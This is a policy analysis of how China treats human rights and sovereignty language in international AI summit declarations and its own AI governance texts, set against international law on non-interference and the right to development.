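# China's Position on Human Rights and Sovereignty Language in AI Summit Declarations

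## AI summits, human rights and sovereignty: the basic notions

Since 2023 governments have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence, each of which has produced at least one political declaration. China endorsed the declarations from Bletchley Park (2023), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), but did not endorse the ministerial statement from Seoul (2024). The Bletchley and Paris texts refer explicitly to human rights, and *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the phrase three times. On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, China issued its own principles for governing AI, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The initiative has provisions on national sovereignty, other countries' internal affairs and the "rights and interests of humanity", but does not use the phrase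 "human rights".

China leaves human rights out of its own text but has accepted references to them in texts that other governments drafted. How odd this is depends on what a state commits to when it endorses a summit declaration, and on what human rights, sovereignty and non-interference mean in international law.

### The summits and their declarations

The United Kingdom convened the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the United Kingdom chaired the second in Seoul in May 2024, France held the third in Paris in February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Brookings's *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes how the agenda shifted gradually from safety towards adoption and economic development. The summit also grew from a closed meeting about risks into an event open to 300,000 people. The next one will take place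 in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who announced the dates, called in the same speech for AI "firmly anchored" in human rights, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of some forty governments that Switzerland chairs this year.

No treaty established the AI summit series. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that it has no secretariat, no open procedure for choosing hosts and no mechanism for checking whether governments kept the promises they made at the previous summit. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host in 2028, but Hickok and colleagues regarded this as unconfirmed as of April 2026. Because there is no permanent body, much depends on the host, which drafts the declaration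 and circulates it to other governments before the summit.

The European Union's internal papers offer a rare view of that process, because the European Commission needs the member states' agreement before it endorses a declaration for the Union. For Paris, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the dates. The Commission received authority to negotiate on 2 December 2024. Member states' delegates discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and sent written comments, and the final version arrived on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. The New Delhi text was also close to final before the summit. The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft sent to EU delegations on 10 February 2026, with the letters A, B and C where the endorsing countries' names would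 go. Apart from small corrections of grammar and spelling, the draft matches the declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) later published, including the words "respecting national sovereignty".

Heads of government did not negotiate this wording in the conference hall. It is also hard to infer a country's preferences from a finished declaration. The circulated New Delhi draft does not record which government asked for which phrase, so a reference to sovereignty that suits China may have come from China, from India as host, or from another government. A state's endorsement is good evidence that it could accept the text, but poor evidence that it wanted every part of it.

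States can also join a declaration after the summit. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after that summit. The New Delhi declaration has 89 endorsers in the copy on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), but 92 on the Indian ministry's own page, which also lists Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala.

Lawyers have recently tried to clarify what endorsers of such texts commit themselves to. In 2026 the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, provisionally adopted a definition of "non-legally binding international agreements". Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* reproduces the definition, which covers written agreements between states or international organisations that, "as such", create no rights or obligations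 and have no other binding effects under international law. Rolf Einar Fife, who chaired the drafting committee, explained in his statement to the Commission, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026), that the committee used "as such" to leave room for indirect legal relevance. Some members had observed, for example, that a non-binding agreement can count as practice that helps to interpret a treaty.

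No state can therefore bring a legal claim against China for breaching the Bletchley Declaration. Another government could still cite the declaration as a sign of how its endorsers understand their existing treaty duties. That argument would be modest, because the law of treaties gives such practice full weight only if it establishes that the parties agree on what the treaty means. A passing reference to human rights in an opening paragraph will rarely establish such agreement.

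A non-binding text may also refer to obligations that exist elsewhere without adding to them. Santalova attributes this point to Xinmin Ma, the Commission's Chinese member, among others. Members sit in a personal capacity, so this is not an official Chinese position. The point helps explain how a government can endorse human rights wording with few legal consequences.

Governments nevertheless care about the wording. The United States declined to join the Paris statement and then endorsed the one from New Delhi. Brookings links the endorsement to the New Delhi text's references to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, since Washington was then rejecting global governance of AI. Verbs also matter, because in UN usage to "take note" of something implies neither approval nor disapproval. The New Delhi endorsers take note of most of the initiatives in their declaration, whereas the countries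 in the Bletchley text "affirm" and "resolve".

Summit declarations also reuse wording from earlier texts. Diplomats use "agreed language" to mean phrases that governments have already accepted and will find awkward to refuse later. The leaders' declaration from Seoul, published by Australia's Department of Industry as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), expressly builds on the Bletchley summit and draws on a UN General Assembly resolution and on principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A phrase dropped from one summit text is therefore harder to bring back, which is one reason rights groups count mentions of human rights in non-binding documents.

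### Human rights and the treaties China has joined

In international law, human rights are obligations that states owe to individuals. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, listed these rights, and two treaties of 1966 made most of them binding law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and voting, among other rights, and states that join it must respect and ensure these rights immediately. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers matters such as work, health, education and an adequate standard of living, and states that join it undertake to work towards fully realising these rights over time, using the maximum of their available resources. Each covenant has a committee of independent experts that examines reports from the member states.

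This legal background distinguishes human rights wording from a promise to protect privacy or avoid discrimination. A government can honour a sentence about data protection by passing a law against companies that misuse customer records, while exempting its own police. Human rights law applies first of all to the police. A declaration that lists many protections but doesn't mention human rights may therefore set many expectations for companies and few for the state.

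China signed the economic and social covenant in October 1997 and ratified it in March 2001, stating that it would apply the provision on trade unions consistently with its own constitution and labour laws. In October 1998 it signed the civil and political covenant, the UN treaty with the most direct bearing on surveillance and censorship, but has not ratified it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. But mainland China has no treaty obligation to provide the civil and political covenant's specific guarantees or to report to its committee. The covenant continued to apply in Hong Kong and Macau after Britain and Portugal handed them back. China is also a party to most other UN human rights treaties, including the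 conventions on racial discrimination, discrimination against women, torture, the rights of the child and the rights of persons with disabilities.

In the Seoul ministerial statement, the ministers affirm the importance of acting consistently with international human rights law "in accordance with each state's obligations". Those obligations are narrower for a state that has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

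### Sovereignty, non-interference and the right to development

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory and affairs. Under Article 2(1) of its Charter, the UN is based on the "sovereign equality" of its members, so a microstate and a great power have the same legal standing.

People often cite Article 2(7) of the Charter as the source of non-interference. Under that paragraph the United Nations may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. The paragraph restrains the organisation, however, and does not directly regulate how one state treats another. For that one has to look mainly to customary law, the rules that arise when states follow a practice consistently and regard it as a legal duty. (Article 2(4) of the Charter separately prohibits the threat or use of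 force.)

The International Court of Justice gave the standard account of the customary rule against intervention in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for the contra rebels. To be a prohibited intervention, an act must involve coercion and bear on something the other state has the right to decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system. Arming and training the rebels met both conditions. The Court did not consider cutting off aid and imposing a trade embargo a breach of the rule, which shows how strict the coercion requirement can be.

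The Court used the term "intervention", but Chinese officials writing in English usually prefer "interference", which suggests something milder and therefore easier to commit. The difference largely disappears in Chinese, where *ganshe* covers both and appears in the Chinese text of Article 2(7). This may be the source of some of the disagreement about what China means by non-interference.

The right to development is younger and more contested. The UN General Assembly proclaimed it in a declaration of December 1986, by 146 votes to one, with the United States against and eight abstentions. Article 1 describes it as an inalienable human right of "every human person and all peoples" to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. The declaration is not binding in itself, although it draws on binding treaties. Much of the later disagreement arises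 because both persons and peoples hold the right. A government can claim to exercise it on its people's behalf against richer states that withhold technology or finance, but an individual can also assert it against that government. The declaration supports both readings. Under Article 2, the human person is the central subject of development, and states have both a right and a duty to form national development policies. Under Article 6, all human rights are indivisible, and states should remove obstacles to development that result from failures to observe civil and political rights as well as economic ones.

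### Whether criticism counts as interference

Much of the dispute over China's position depends on the narrower legal question of whether a government interferes in another state's affairs when it criticises that state's human rights record.

Under the test from the Nicaragua case, criticism alone is not unlawful intervention. A critical speech or report coerces nobody, and a state that has accepted international obligations on a subject is no longer free to decide it just as it likes. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, reasoned in 1923 that the boundary of domestic jurisdiction is relative and moves as international relations develop. When a state ratifies a treaty against torture, for example, torture is no longer a purely domestic matter for that state. In 1989 the Institute of International Law, a private association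 of leading jurists, concluded in a resolution that purely verbal expressions of concern about human rights violations are lawful in all circumstances.

States that object to such criticism can cite a 1981 General Assembly declaration on intervention and interference, under which states have a duty not to exploit or distort human rights issues as a means of interfering in other states' internal affairs. The declaration has weak standing as law because Western states voted against it, but the concern behind it is real. Powerful states do choose their targets, and their criticism often comes with sanctions or export controls, which makes the question of coercion harder to dismiss. The legal objection is better aimed at those measures, or at the selectivity, than at the criticism itself. A government that treats every critical statement as interference is asking for a broader rule than the one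 the Court described.

Both sides repeatedly cite the 1993 Vienna Declaration, which 171 states, including China, adopted by consensus at the World Conference on Human Rights. Paragraph 4 calls the promotion and protection of all human rights "a legitimate concern of the international community", which is hard to reconcile with the view that a state's human rights record is its own business. Chinese diplomats and others have since relied on a phrase in paragraph 5 about the significance of "national and regional particularities" and of differing historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. Asian governments, including China's, had put similar words in their Bangkok Declaration a few months earlier.

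Under paragraph 5, states must bear the particularities in mind, but this requirement is in a subordinate clause. The main clause gives states a duty to promote and protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". Paragraph 10 similarly reaffirms the right to development as universal and inalienable, but rules out lack of development as a justification for curtailing internationally recognised rights. On the ordinary reading, national conditions can affect how a state carries out its duties but do not determine whether it has them.

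The Vienna Declaration is non-binding and does not specify what other governments may do about their legitimate concern beyond voicing it. It does provide a way to interpret the clauses on national circumstances in AI texts. Such wording appears twice in the Bletchley Declaration, both times qualifying how countries classify risks or design their policies. Neither clause is attached to the sentences on human rights.

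## What China means by sovereignty, development and rights in AI governance

China wrote the Global AI Governance Initiative alone, so it is better evidence of the wording China prefers than the Bletchley clauses on national circumstances, which many governments negotiated. Xi Jinping announced the initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. It reached the UN's other members after Ambassador Zhang Jun asked the Secretary-General, in his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), to circulate the English text as a General Assembly document.

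### Who holds the rights in the Global AI Governance Initiative

The initiative has three introductory paragraphs and eleven paragraphs of recommendations. The recommendations on rights, protections and sovereignty benefit quite different parties:

| Subject | Who benefits | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| People-centred AI | Humanity as a whole | Nobody in particular |
| Supplying AI abroad | The receiving state | Foreign suppliers |
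| Interference by means of AI | The targeted state | Anyone who uses AI against it |
| Equal development of AI | All countries | Countries with a technological lead |
| Human control | Nobody in particular | Research and development bodies |
| Privacy | Individuals, by implication | Lawmakers and developers |
| Non-discrimination | People of any ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender | Developers |
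| Ethics and accountability | "Various groups" | Bodies involved in AI |
| A voice in global governance | Developing countries | All countries |

The English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the word "rights" four times: twice for countries, once for humanity and once for groups, but never for an individual. The ministry's Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, separates countries from the others more sharply. It uses *quanli*, the ordinary legal word for rights, for countries and *quanyi*, a compound of "rights" and "interests", for humanity and groups. It does not use *renquan*, the word for human rights.

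This is limited evidence, because *quanyi* is also the standard term in Chinese statutes on consumers and women, where it covers claims that people can take to court. The adjective before it matters more. The English version refers to the "legitimate" rights and interests of various groups, but the Chinese *hefa* literally means "lawful". A group can therefore rely on the phrase only as far as its own country's law already protects it, whereas human rights are meant to provide a standard for judging that law. The English is also misleading where it pairs respect for humanity's rights with "ensuring social security", which sounds like pensions. The Chinese *shehui anquan* means the safety of society, which is closer to public security.

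The initiative contains real protections. It calls on developers to keep AI under human control, to make it possible to review, monitor and trace, and to avoid bias when they collect data and design algorithms. But the privacy paragraph opposes "illegal" collection of personal information, so it does not cover surveillance that a statute allows. The list of grounds for non-discrimination omits political opinion, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights names, though the list ends in "etc.", so the omission is not conclusive. These protections mostly restrain companies and criminals, and none clearly restrains a government acting under its own laws.

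Under the sovereignty paragraph, those who supply AI abroad should respect the receiving state's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, or intervene in another country's internal affairs, social system or social order. The Chinese text is stricter on suppliers, who should also accept the jurisdiction of the receiving state's law, a phrase missing from the English. It is narrower on manipulation and interference, because it opposes the use of an *advantage* in AI technology, which suggests that the drafters had the leading powers in mind. Its punctuation also suggests that manipulating opinion is a means of interfering in another country, whereas the English reads as a list of separate wrongs. On the Chinese reading, the clause doesn't cover a government that uses AI to manipulate its own citizens.

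Many governments share China's concern about foreign disinformation, but the clause is broader than the customary international law rule against intervention, which prohibits only coercive interference. A foreign chatbot that describes a country's leaders unfavourably to its residents does not coerce anyone, but officials could still accuse the chatbot's supplier of interfering in "social order".

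Under the initiative, countries also have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It accordingly opposes "ideological lines", exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. The apparent target is the United States, which had tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China on 17 October 2023, one day before Xi's announcement. The Chinese text objects to *maliciously* obstructing the supply chain. The English version drops that adverb, which leaves China room to defend export controls of its own. The complaint has some force for the many countries that cannot make such chips. But China is asking for more than existing law provides, because sovereign equality does not oblige one state to sell its technology to another, and the Nicaragua judgment does not help a state challenge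 an embargo.

China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international body to govern AI. It welcomes participation by companies, research institutes and civil organisations, but says decisions should rest on consensus and on full respect for differences between countries' policies. The condition about policy differences is a national-circumstances clause that applies to international AI governance in general.

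### A chatbot that must suppress political speech

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power. Under rules of this kind, a regulator could order a company to block its chatbot's answers about a banned opposition party.

Under the sovereignty clause, the company should obey the order. Under the Chinese wording, it should also accept that local authorities settle any dispute about the order. The clause has no exception for laws that violate human rights. A defender of the initiative could cite another paragraph, which calls for respecting "relevant international laws" ("applicable" international law in the Chinese text). But that paragraph helps users only if the country has accepted an obligation to protect free expression, and the initiative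 has no rule for which paragraph takes precedence when they conflict.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are also non-binding, but they start with the people a company's conduct affects. Under the Principles, a company should respect internationally recognised human rights wherever it operates, including those in both 1966 covenants, even if the host country has not ratified them.

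Under Principle 23 of the Guiding Principles, a company should comply with applicable law and, where that law conflicts with human rights, look for ways to honour those rights as far as circumstances permit. For the chatbot, this would roughly mean that before the launch the company assesses whom the order could harm and consults people who might suffer from it. It then compares the order with Article 19 of the civil and political covenant, which permits restrictions on expression if they have a basis in law and are necessary for purposes such as protecting national security or the reputations of others. A ban on inciting violence could pass that test, in which case the company could apply it without difficulty, but a ban on mentioning a party because it opposes the government would fail.

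If the order fails the test, the company should interpret it narrowly and apply it only in that country. It should tell users that it is withholding an answer, instead of giving them a false one, and keep as few records as it can of who asked. If it cannot reduce the harm enough, it should consider leaving.

So a company could obey the order under both standards, which differ only on what else it does. Leaving the market would not breach the sovereignty clause either, since the clause does not require a company to sell there. But if the company's home government forced it to leave, China could well call this a unilateral coercive measure.

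The clause can also support users' rights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after the companies behind it told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. By the standard of China's own initiative, Italy had the better argument. How much users gain from the clause depends entirely on the host country's law.

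### How the wording changed from 2024 to 2026

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution that China took through the United Nations, almost reverses the initiative's balance between sovereignty and human rights language. It contains the phrase "human rights" five times, twice in the titles of other texts, and does not mention sovereignty. The Assembly encourages states to build AI into their development plans in line with "national circumstances and priorities", but in the same sentence it asks for full respect for human rights. It adds in the next paragraph that states must respect human rights and fundamental freedoms.

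The Assembly had already agreed to much of this language in March 2024, when it adopted a resolution led by the United States with a very similar definition of trustworthy AI. China's resolution keeps the human rights part of that definition but omits the words "privacy preserving". It also has no equivalent of the paragraph in which the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. China's complaint about coercive measures appears only in a weaker form, as a call for a fair and "non-discriminatory" business environment. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*, the text had more than 140 sponsors. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its help and, on the same occasion, criticised its planned limits on investment in Chinese AI.

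China was evidently willing to put its name to human rights wording when it wanted broad support. The adopted text does not show whether its diplomats proposed that wording or accepted it as a concession. Three days later, the declaration from China's annual AI conference in Shanghai went back to the initiative's vocabulary. China (2025) later submitted that declaration, with its other main AI texts, to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The Shanghai Declaration calls on those who cooperate on AI to respect the receiving country's social system, religious and cultural traditions and values, as well as its laws. This would make the chatbot company's position harder, because it can look up a law but would probably depend on the government to find out what the country's values are.

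The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 has thirteen points and six principles, the second of which is "respect for sovereignty." The word *renquan* (human rights) is again absent from the Chinese text. The plan brings in human rights only indirectly, by supporting implementation of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement that contains human rights commitments. Even there, China adds that digital governance should respect state sovereignty and differences in development.

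At the same 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. By mid-August it had 38 members, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first member to approve it. The agreement will enter into force after three ratifications.

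Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has described the agreement article by article. The agreement aims to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap in access and deal with risks. Any state may apply to join and there are no entry criteria, so a poor human rights record is not a formal obstacle. The members' Council decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, so China has no veto.

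Magliveras does not mention a provision on human rights, and neither does the official summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Summaries can omit a line in a preamble, so the treaty may still mention human rights, but protecting them is probably not one of WAICO's listed purposes. WAICO does follow the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting respect for human rights (Article 1(3)). On sovereignty, SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, writes in its briefing *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO respects national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity".

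The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. That description fits WAICO's emphasis on developing countries, but it fits its legal form less well. In 2023, China spoke of an institution discussed within the UN framework, whereas WAICO is an independent organisation outside it, although one of its functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work.

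Also in July 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presented "digital sovereignty" as the successor to cyber sovereignty, a state's authority over the internet within its borders. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, had defined the term earlier that month at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) paraphrases his definition as the right of countries to choose AI products independently, without being coerced into taking sides. The position paper's full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), adds the right to choose a path of AI development in light of "national conditions" and does not mention human rights.

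The 2023 clause was mainly about suppliers obeying local law, while Jia's definition is directed at third countries that press a government not to buy Chinese AI. The immediate background was a letter that the US State Department had drafted but not sent as of August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews. The draft warned 35 partner governments against "duplicative initiatives" without naming China or WAICO. Jia's definition gives the right to choose to the country, so it doesn't help a resident who wants to use a foreign chatbot that the government has blocked.

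The position paper also states that private governance should not replace state governance. Under this rule, governments lead while companies and others take part, which is closer to multilateral than to multistakeholder governance. This counts against the chatbot company putting its own human rights policy ahead of the regulator's order. Some Chinese scholars extend the argument to the values developers train into models. The Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) quotes one, surnamed Xin, who accepts that such training must address universal technical risks but objects to "a singular ideological template".

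These ideas also appeal outside China. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对*, examine "sovereign AI" in Brazil and Indonesia. They define it as state-led governance that uses the supremacy of sovereignty at home to balance industry against security, and its independence abroad to gain autonomy and influence. This definition is consistent with the legal one, but it covers only what the state can do and leaves out citizens' claims against the state.

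### China's argument that AI serves human rights through development

Chinese diplomats use the phrase "human rights" in some settings, and they raise the subject themselves at the UN Human Rights Council. On 16 September 2026, China's mission in Geneva and the China NGO Network for International Exchanges held a side event on how AI can empower "human rights development". Xinhua's *China hosts event themed "AI empowering human rights development" in Geneva* (2026) reports that nearly 100 people attended. Wang Nian, a counsellor at the mission, told them that China had presented the Council with a series of joint statements on AI's role in promoting human rights and a resolution on "accessibility for all".

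Chinese white papers have said for decades that subsistence and development are the primary human rights. By this reasoning, people cannot enjoy health care, education or work without resources. AI can add to those resources and bring services to people who lack them, so giving poorer countries access to AI is human rights work, and withholding it does harm. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* cites a Chinese research institute's claim that China has told the UN that development is a fundamental human right in the digital era.

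This view has considerable merit. There seems to be no good reason to exclude AI from the resources that China must use under the economic and social covenant. The side event also gave concrete examples: assistive devices for disabled people in Beijing, early screening for autism in Algeria, and tools for people who stutter or have Alzheimer's disease. Human rights debates about AI that cover only surveillance and bias would leave out all of these uses.

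Putting development first is difficult when the same technology also restricts liberty. A city's camera network may reduce traffic deaths and also identify everyone who attended a protest. If development takes priority, the lives saved can seem enough to justify both uses. But if rights are indivisible, as the 1986 declaration on the right to development holds, the city needs a separate justification for identifying protesters, however many lives the cameras save. China's argument gives reasons to build the network but no test for whether the city may use it to identify protesters.

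Wu Jianshe, one of the speakers at the side event, spoke about the "right to be heard." Wu described speech disorders and dementia as the obstacles and better technology as the remedy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects a person's right to speak without state interference. Liu Zhenzhong of the NGO Network acknowledged that AI poses governance risks, but Xinhua did not mention censorship or state surveillance in its account of the meeting.

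## What the summit declarations say and which ones China endorsed

China can choose which human rights to talk about at its own events in Geneva, but other governments wrote the drafts at the AI summits. The four summits produced five main texts, because Seoul had separate ones for leaders and ministers. China endorsed three of the five texts.

The table lists every mention of human rights and sovereignty in the declarations. The Bletchley wording comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the Seoul wording from Australia's Department of Industry, the Paris wording from the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi wording from the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

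| Text | China | Human rights | Sovereignty | National circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Endorsed | Three: "protect human rights and fundamental freedoms"; "the enjoyment of human rights"; "the protection of human rights" | None | "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" (twice) |
| Seoul, leaders, 21 May 2024 | Not invited to the leaders' session | One: "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights" | None | None |
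| Seoul, ministers, 22 May 2024 | Attended but did not endorse | Two: "international human rights law"; "protecting human rights and fundamental freedoms" | None | "in line with applicable domestic and international frameworks"; "in accordance with each state's obligations" |
| Paris, February 2025 | Endorsed | Three: "human rights based"; "human rights law"; "the protection of human rights" | None | "countries must have ownership of their transition strategies"; "in compliance with countries frameworks" |
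| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | None | One: "respecting national sovereignty" | "respecting national laws" |

Only the Bletchley text contains the phrase "national circumstances". The other entries in the last column serve a similar purpose in looser terms, so including them is partly a matter of judgement.

### What endorsers undertake on human rights

The Bletchley Declaration first mentions human rights where the countries "welcome" the international community's efforts so far to cooperate on AI, with the protection of human rights as one of several aims. They make no commitment in this passage. In the second mention, which is firmer, they "affirm the need" to use AI for good in health, education, food security and other fields, so that people can enjoy their human rights. AI is described there as a means of fulfilling rights, which is very close to the argument China makes at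 the UN Human Rights Council.

Only the third mention is about AI as a danger to rights. The countries welcome the recognition that a list of matters "needs to be addressed", starting with the protection of human rights, ahead of transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy. At the end of the paragraph they affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". This is the closest the declaration comes to a commitment on human rights, without specifying who should do what. The countries use "resolve", their strongest verb, four times in sentences about cooperation, a scientific research network and further dialogue, but never in one about human rights.

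One of the Bletchley Declaration's clauses on national circumstances could still affect rights indirectly. It allows countries to classify AI risks, including damage to human rights, according to their national circumstances. A government could class face recognition in public squares as low-risk and argue that this was consistent with the declaration.

The Paris statement uses more ambitious terms than Bletchley but weaker language of commitment. The phrase "human rights based" is ambitious because it makes rights the foundation of AI and not just one concern among many. In that sentence, however, the summit "has laid" an approach that "will enable" AI to have this quality, and nobody undertakes to make it so. Human rights law comes up two paragraphs later, where the signatories agree that the world should think about it but don't agree to apply it: they "underline the need for a global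 reflection" on questions such as safety, innovation, gender equality, intellectual property and respect for international law.

The Paris signatories reaffirm a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and set up a scientific panel, both of which the UN General Assembly had already agreed to in the Global Digital Compact. This suited China, which wanted AI governance to be discussed within the UN.

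The Paris statement also has footnotes, which the Canadian copy omits but Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces. One limits the whole statement to civil uses of AI. This presumably excludes armies but not police forces, and it fits poorly with the reference to humanitarian law, which mainly governs armed conflict. Another qualifies the call for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" with the words "in line with the World Summit on the Information Society". At that UN summit, held in 2003 and 2005, governments agreed that policy authority over internet-related public issues is the sovereign right of states. They also endorsed a role for companies and civil society and reaffirmed human rights. The footnote can therefore be read in more than one way, but it does link the Paris statement indirectly to sovereignty, which a word count would not show.

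That footnote was added late, since it is absent from the draft in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The draft is dated 7 February, three days after the Commission submitted what it called the final version. The same paragraph of the draft has a sentence about "mapping" existing areas of AI governance, while in the published statement the signatories merely take note of discussions in international forums. Some government evidently still cared about who governs AI in the last days before the summit, but the drafts don't identify it. All three references to human rights are the same in the draft and the published statement.

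The New Delhi declaration commits its endorsers to less than any of the other summit declarations. They "take note" six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short text. The declaration mentions sovereignty in one of its few active promises, that participants "will work to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty," on how AI could serve humanity. It is hard to see how fostering understanding could violate anyone's sovereignty, so the phrase restricts very little. It also omits the more specific demands of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, such as obedience by foreign suppliers or non-interference in a country's social system. The phrase is probably useful to China mainly as agreed language for the next negotiation.

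The New Delhi text does not mention human rights, privacy, discrimination, bias, transparency or accountability, and it does not use the word "safety". "Democratic" appears in the title of a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, where it means that many countries should have access to the technology. A wish to avoid anything resembling regulation explains these omissions better than an objection to the term "human rights". Drafters who objected only to that term could have kept privacy and non-discrimination, which China's own initiative includes.

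### China's absence from the Seoul texts

The G7 members, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union issued the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, after a virtual session of leaders. The declaration calls for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". No other text in the series links human rights to democracy in this way, which might suggest that China stayed away because of this wording.

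China had no opportunity to refuse, however. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the organisers invited China only to the ministerial meeting, as they had at Bletchley. China's absence may well be why the small group of mostly rich democracies could write about democratic values. In the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, Yang's *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* (2024) described the declaration as promoting safe, innovative and inclusive use of AI, and listed its backers.

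Twenty-seven countries and the EU joined the ministerial statement of 22 May. China did not, although its officials were there. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments at the sessions. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* adds that China took part in that day's discussions on AI safety, and that Britain looked forward to "continued engagement". MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports that China was present but not part of the agreements. None of these sources explains why China did not join, and no public explanation from the Chinese government is known.

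The human rights wording might have been the obstacle, although the ministers do not mention democracy. Their firmest reference to rights is about acting consistently with human rights law, and it appears in a paragraph on chemical and biological weapons. It goes further than Bletchley or Paris in one respect, because it concerns how states themselves should act. A government that dislikes outside scrutiny might have hesitated over it.

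But the ministers referred only to each state's existing obligations, and China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not ratified it either, and both joined the statement. Any objection China had to the Seoul wording in May 2024 did not last long, since about six weeks later it secured a General Assembly resolution with firmer human rights wording, and within nine months it had signed the Paris statement.

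The practical parts of the statement are at least as likely to explain why China did not endorse it. The ministers recognised their role in promoting credible external evaluations of powerful models developed in their countries. They planned to share evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, and to work on thresholds for severe risk. China had no such institute at the time. It announced a rough counterpart around the time of the Paris summit, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Beijing may have been unwilling to expose Chinese models to foreign evaluators, or may have had no body ready to take part. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit China's later conduct better than an objection to human rights does. China was also not opposed to everything at Seoul, as the UK government noted that a Chinese company signed a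 separate set of safety commitments there.

A country's absence from a statement can also mean very little. Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not listed under the ministerial statement, and nobody takes Ireland's absence as an objection to human rights.

### The Paris statement, with China and without the United States and Britain

The Canadian list has 60 signatories, 58 of them states. The longer list from Digital Watch also has international bodies, companies and advocacy groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American organisation that campaigns for civil rights online and opposes state surveillance. Both it and the Chinese government signed, which suggests that the statement required little of either.

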